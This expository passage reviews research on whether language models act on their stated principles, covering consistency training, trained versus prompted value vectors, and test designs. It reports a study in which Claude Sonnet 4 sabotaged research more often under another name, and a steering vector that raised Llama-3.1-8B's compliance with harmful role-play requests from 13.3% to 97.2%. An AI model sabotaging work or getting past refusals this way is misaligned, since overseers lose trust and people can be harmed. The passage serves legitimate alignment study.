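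Models can also be trained to make their explanations and behaviour agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model state a rule for how it handles a type of request, then rewards agreement between the rule and its responses. The training can change the explanation, the behaviour or both. All three versions increased agreement, including on principles and types of request left out of training. Changing the explanation makes a descriptive account more accurate, while changing the behaviour makes a first-principles account true. Both can have side effects. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own records to improve their self-reports, the models' behaviour changed too.

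Consistency between a model's stated rule and its behaviour has no bearing on whether the rule is good. A model whose stated rule is to refuse every request, and which always follows it, is perfectly consistent but useless. If the stated rule is bad, training the model to follow it would entrench the error, much as a false survey answer can become someone's real opinion.

Models can also learn to apply principles without holding any particular ones. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to draft an answer, criticise it against whatever principles the developer supplies, and revise it. It then tests the model on principles and subjects that were not in its training. Users can check the written critique, but success on these tests would show that the model can follow a principle it is given, not how it behaves without one.

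### Values from training and values from a prompt

A model told "you value security" may produce the same sentences as a model that learned to value security in training. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined whether the internal processes are also the same. They mainly studied small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement and benevolence.

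The researchers collected answers to real users' questions, with and without an instruction to hold a value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed it. For each value, Han and colleagues then calculated

v = average internal activity when the answer expresses the value − average activity when it does not

The researchers did this separately for trained-in and prompted values, which gave two patterns of activity per value. The two patterns overlapped, and adding either one to a model's activity made the model express the value more strongly, even in languages they had not used to find the pattern.

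The researchers then removed what the trained-in and prompted patterns had in common. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, averaged over five languages, the full trained-in pattern had raised scores by 1.74 points and the full prompted pattern by 2.21. After the removal, the trained-in pattern raised scores by only 0.47 points, while the prompted pattern still raised them by 1.62. The trained-in pattern produced more varied wording, while the prompted one tended to repeat obvious keywords such as "success".

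The part found only in prompted values also seems to make models follow instructions in general. It was similar across all ten values, so Han and colleagues averaged it and tested the average on an unrelated task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests, along with instructions to play a character who would comply. On one set of requests, adding the average raised the model's compliance rate from 13.3% to 97.2%.

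A model that says "I value security" because of a prompt may therefore be partly expressing a tendency to follow instructions. The same tendency could lead it to express the opposite value if instructed differently. A plain-language summary of *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* concludes that training and prompting are not simple substitutes. However, the study examined values that came from the models' ordinary training, and the researchers mostly measured what models wrote about values. Training on a written constitution might give different results, and questionnaire scores are not enough to predict what a model would do in a scenario that tempts it to commit blackmail.

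### Evidence that a principle is at work

To show that someone acts on a principle and doesn't merely recite it, a researcher needs cases in which the principle and its rivals recommend different choices. Suppose developers train three copies of a model on the same decisions, such as refusing to falsify a company's accounts. The first copy also learns that deception is wrong, the second learns that employees should obey company rules, and the third sees only the decisions. Both principles forbid falsifying the accounts, so all three copies should refuse. The researcher then describes a company whose rules require staff to mislead customers. If the first copy refuses and the second complies, the written principles have changed what the models do. If all three behave alike, the two that learned principles have probably only learned what to say about their decisions.

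The researcher should not mention the principle in these tests or ask about values beforehand, since a reminder could act like a prompt. Irrelevant changes to the scenario should also not affect the model's behavior. A model governed by a principle against sabotage would behave the same way under any name, but Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

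A similar experiment with people would record their choices, have a random half state and defend a principle, and then offer everyone real choices some weeks later. Strandberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people can become more altruistic by arguing for a false belief about their values. If people who argued for such a belief later gave away more of their own money than the other half did, including to causes the experimenter had never mentioned, they would have begun to act on the principle they had adopted.

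With a language model, researchers can also intervene on the decision process. They could look for the internal activity that represents honesty, weaken it, and see whether the model still refuses to mislead customers. They would need to check that they had not damaged its ability to understand the question. If it refused less often and its unrelated decisions stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that honesty had been guiding its refusals. If it stopped talking about honesty but still refused, something else was producing the refusals.
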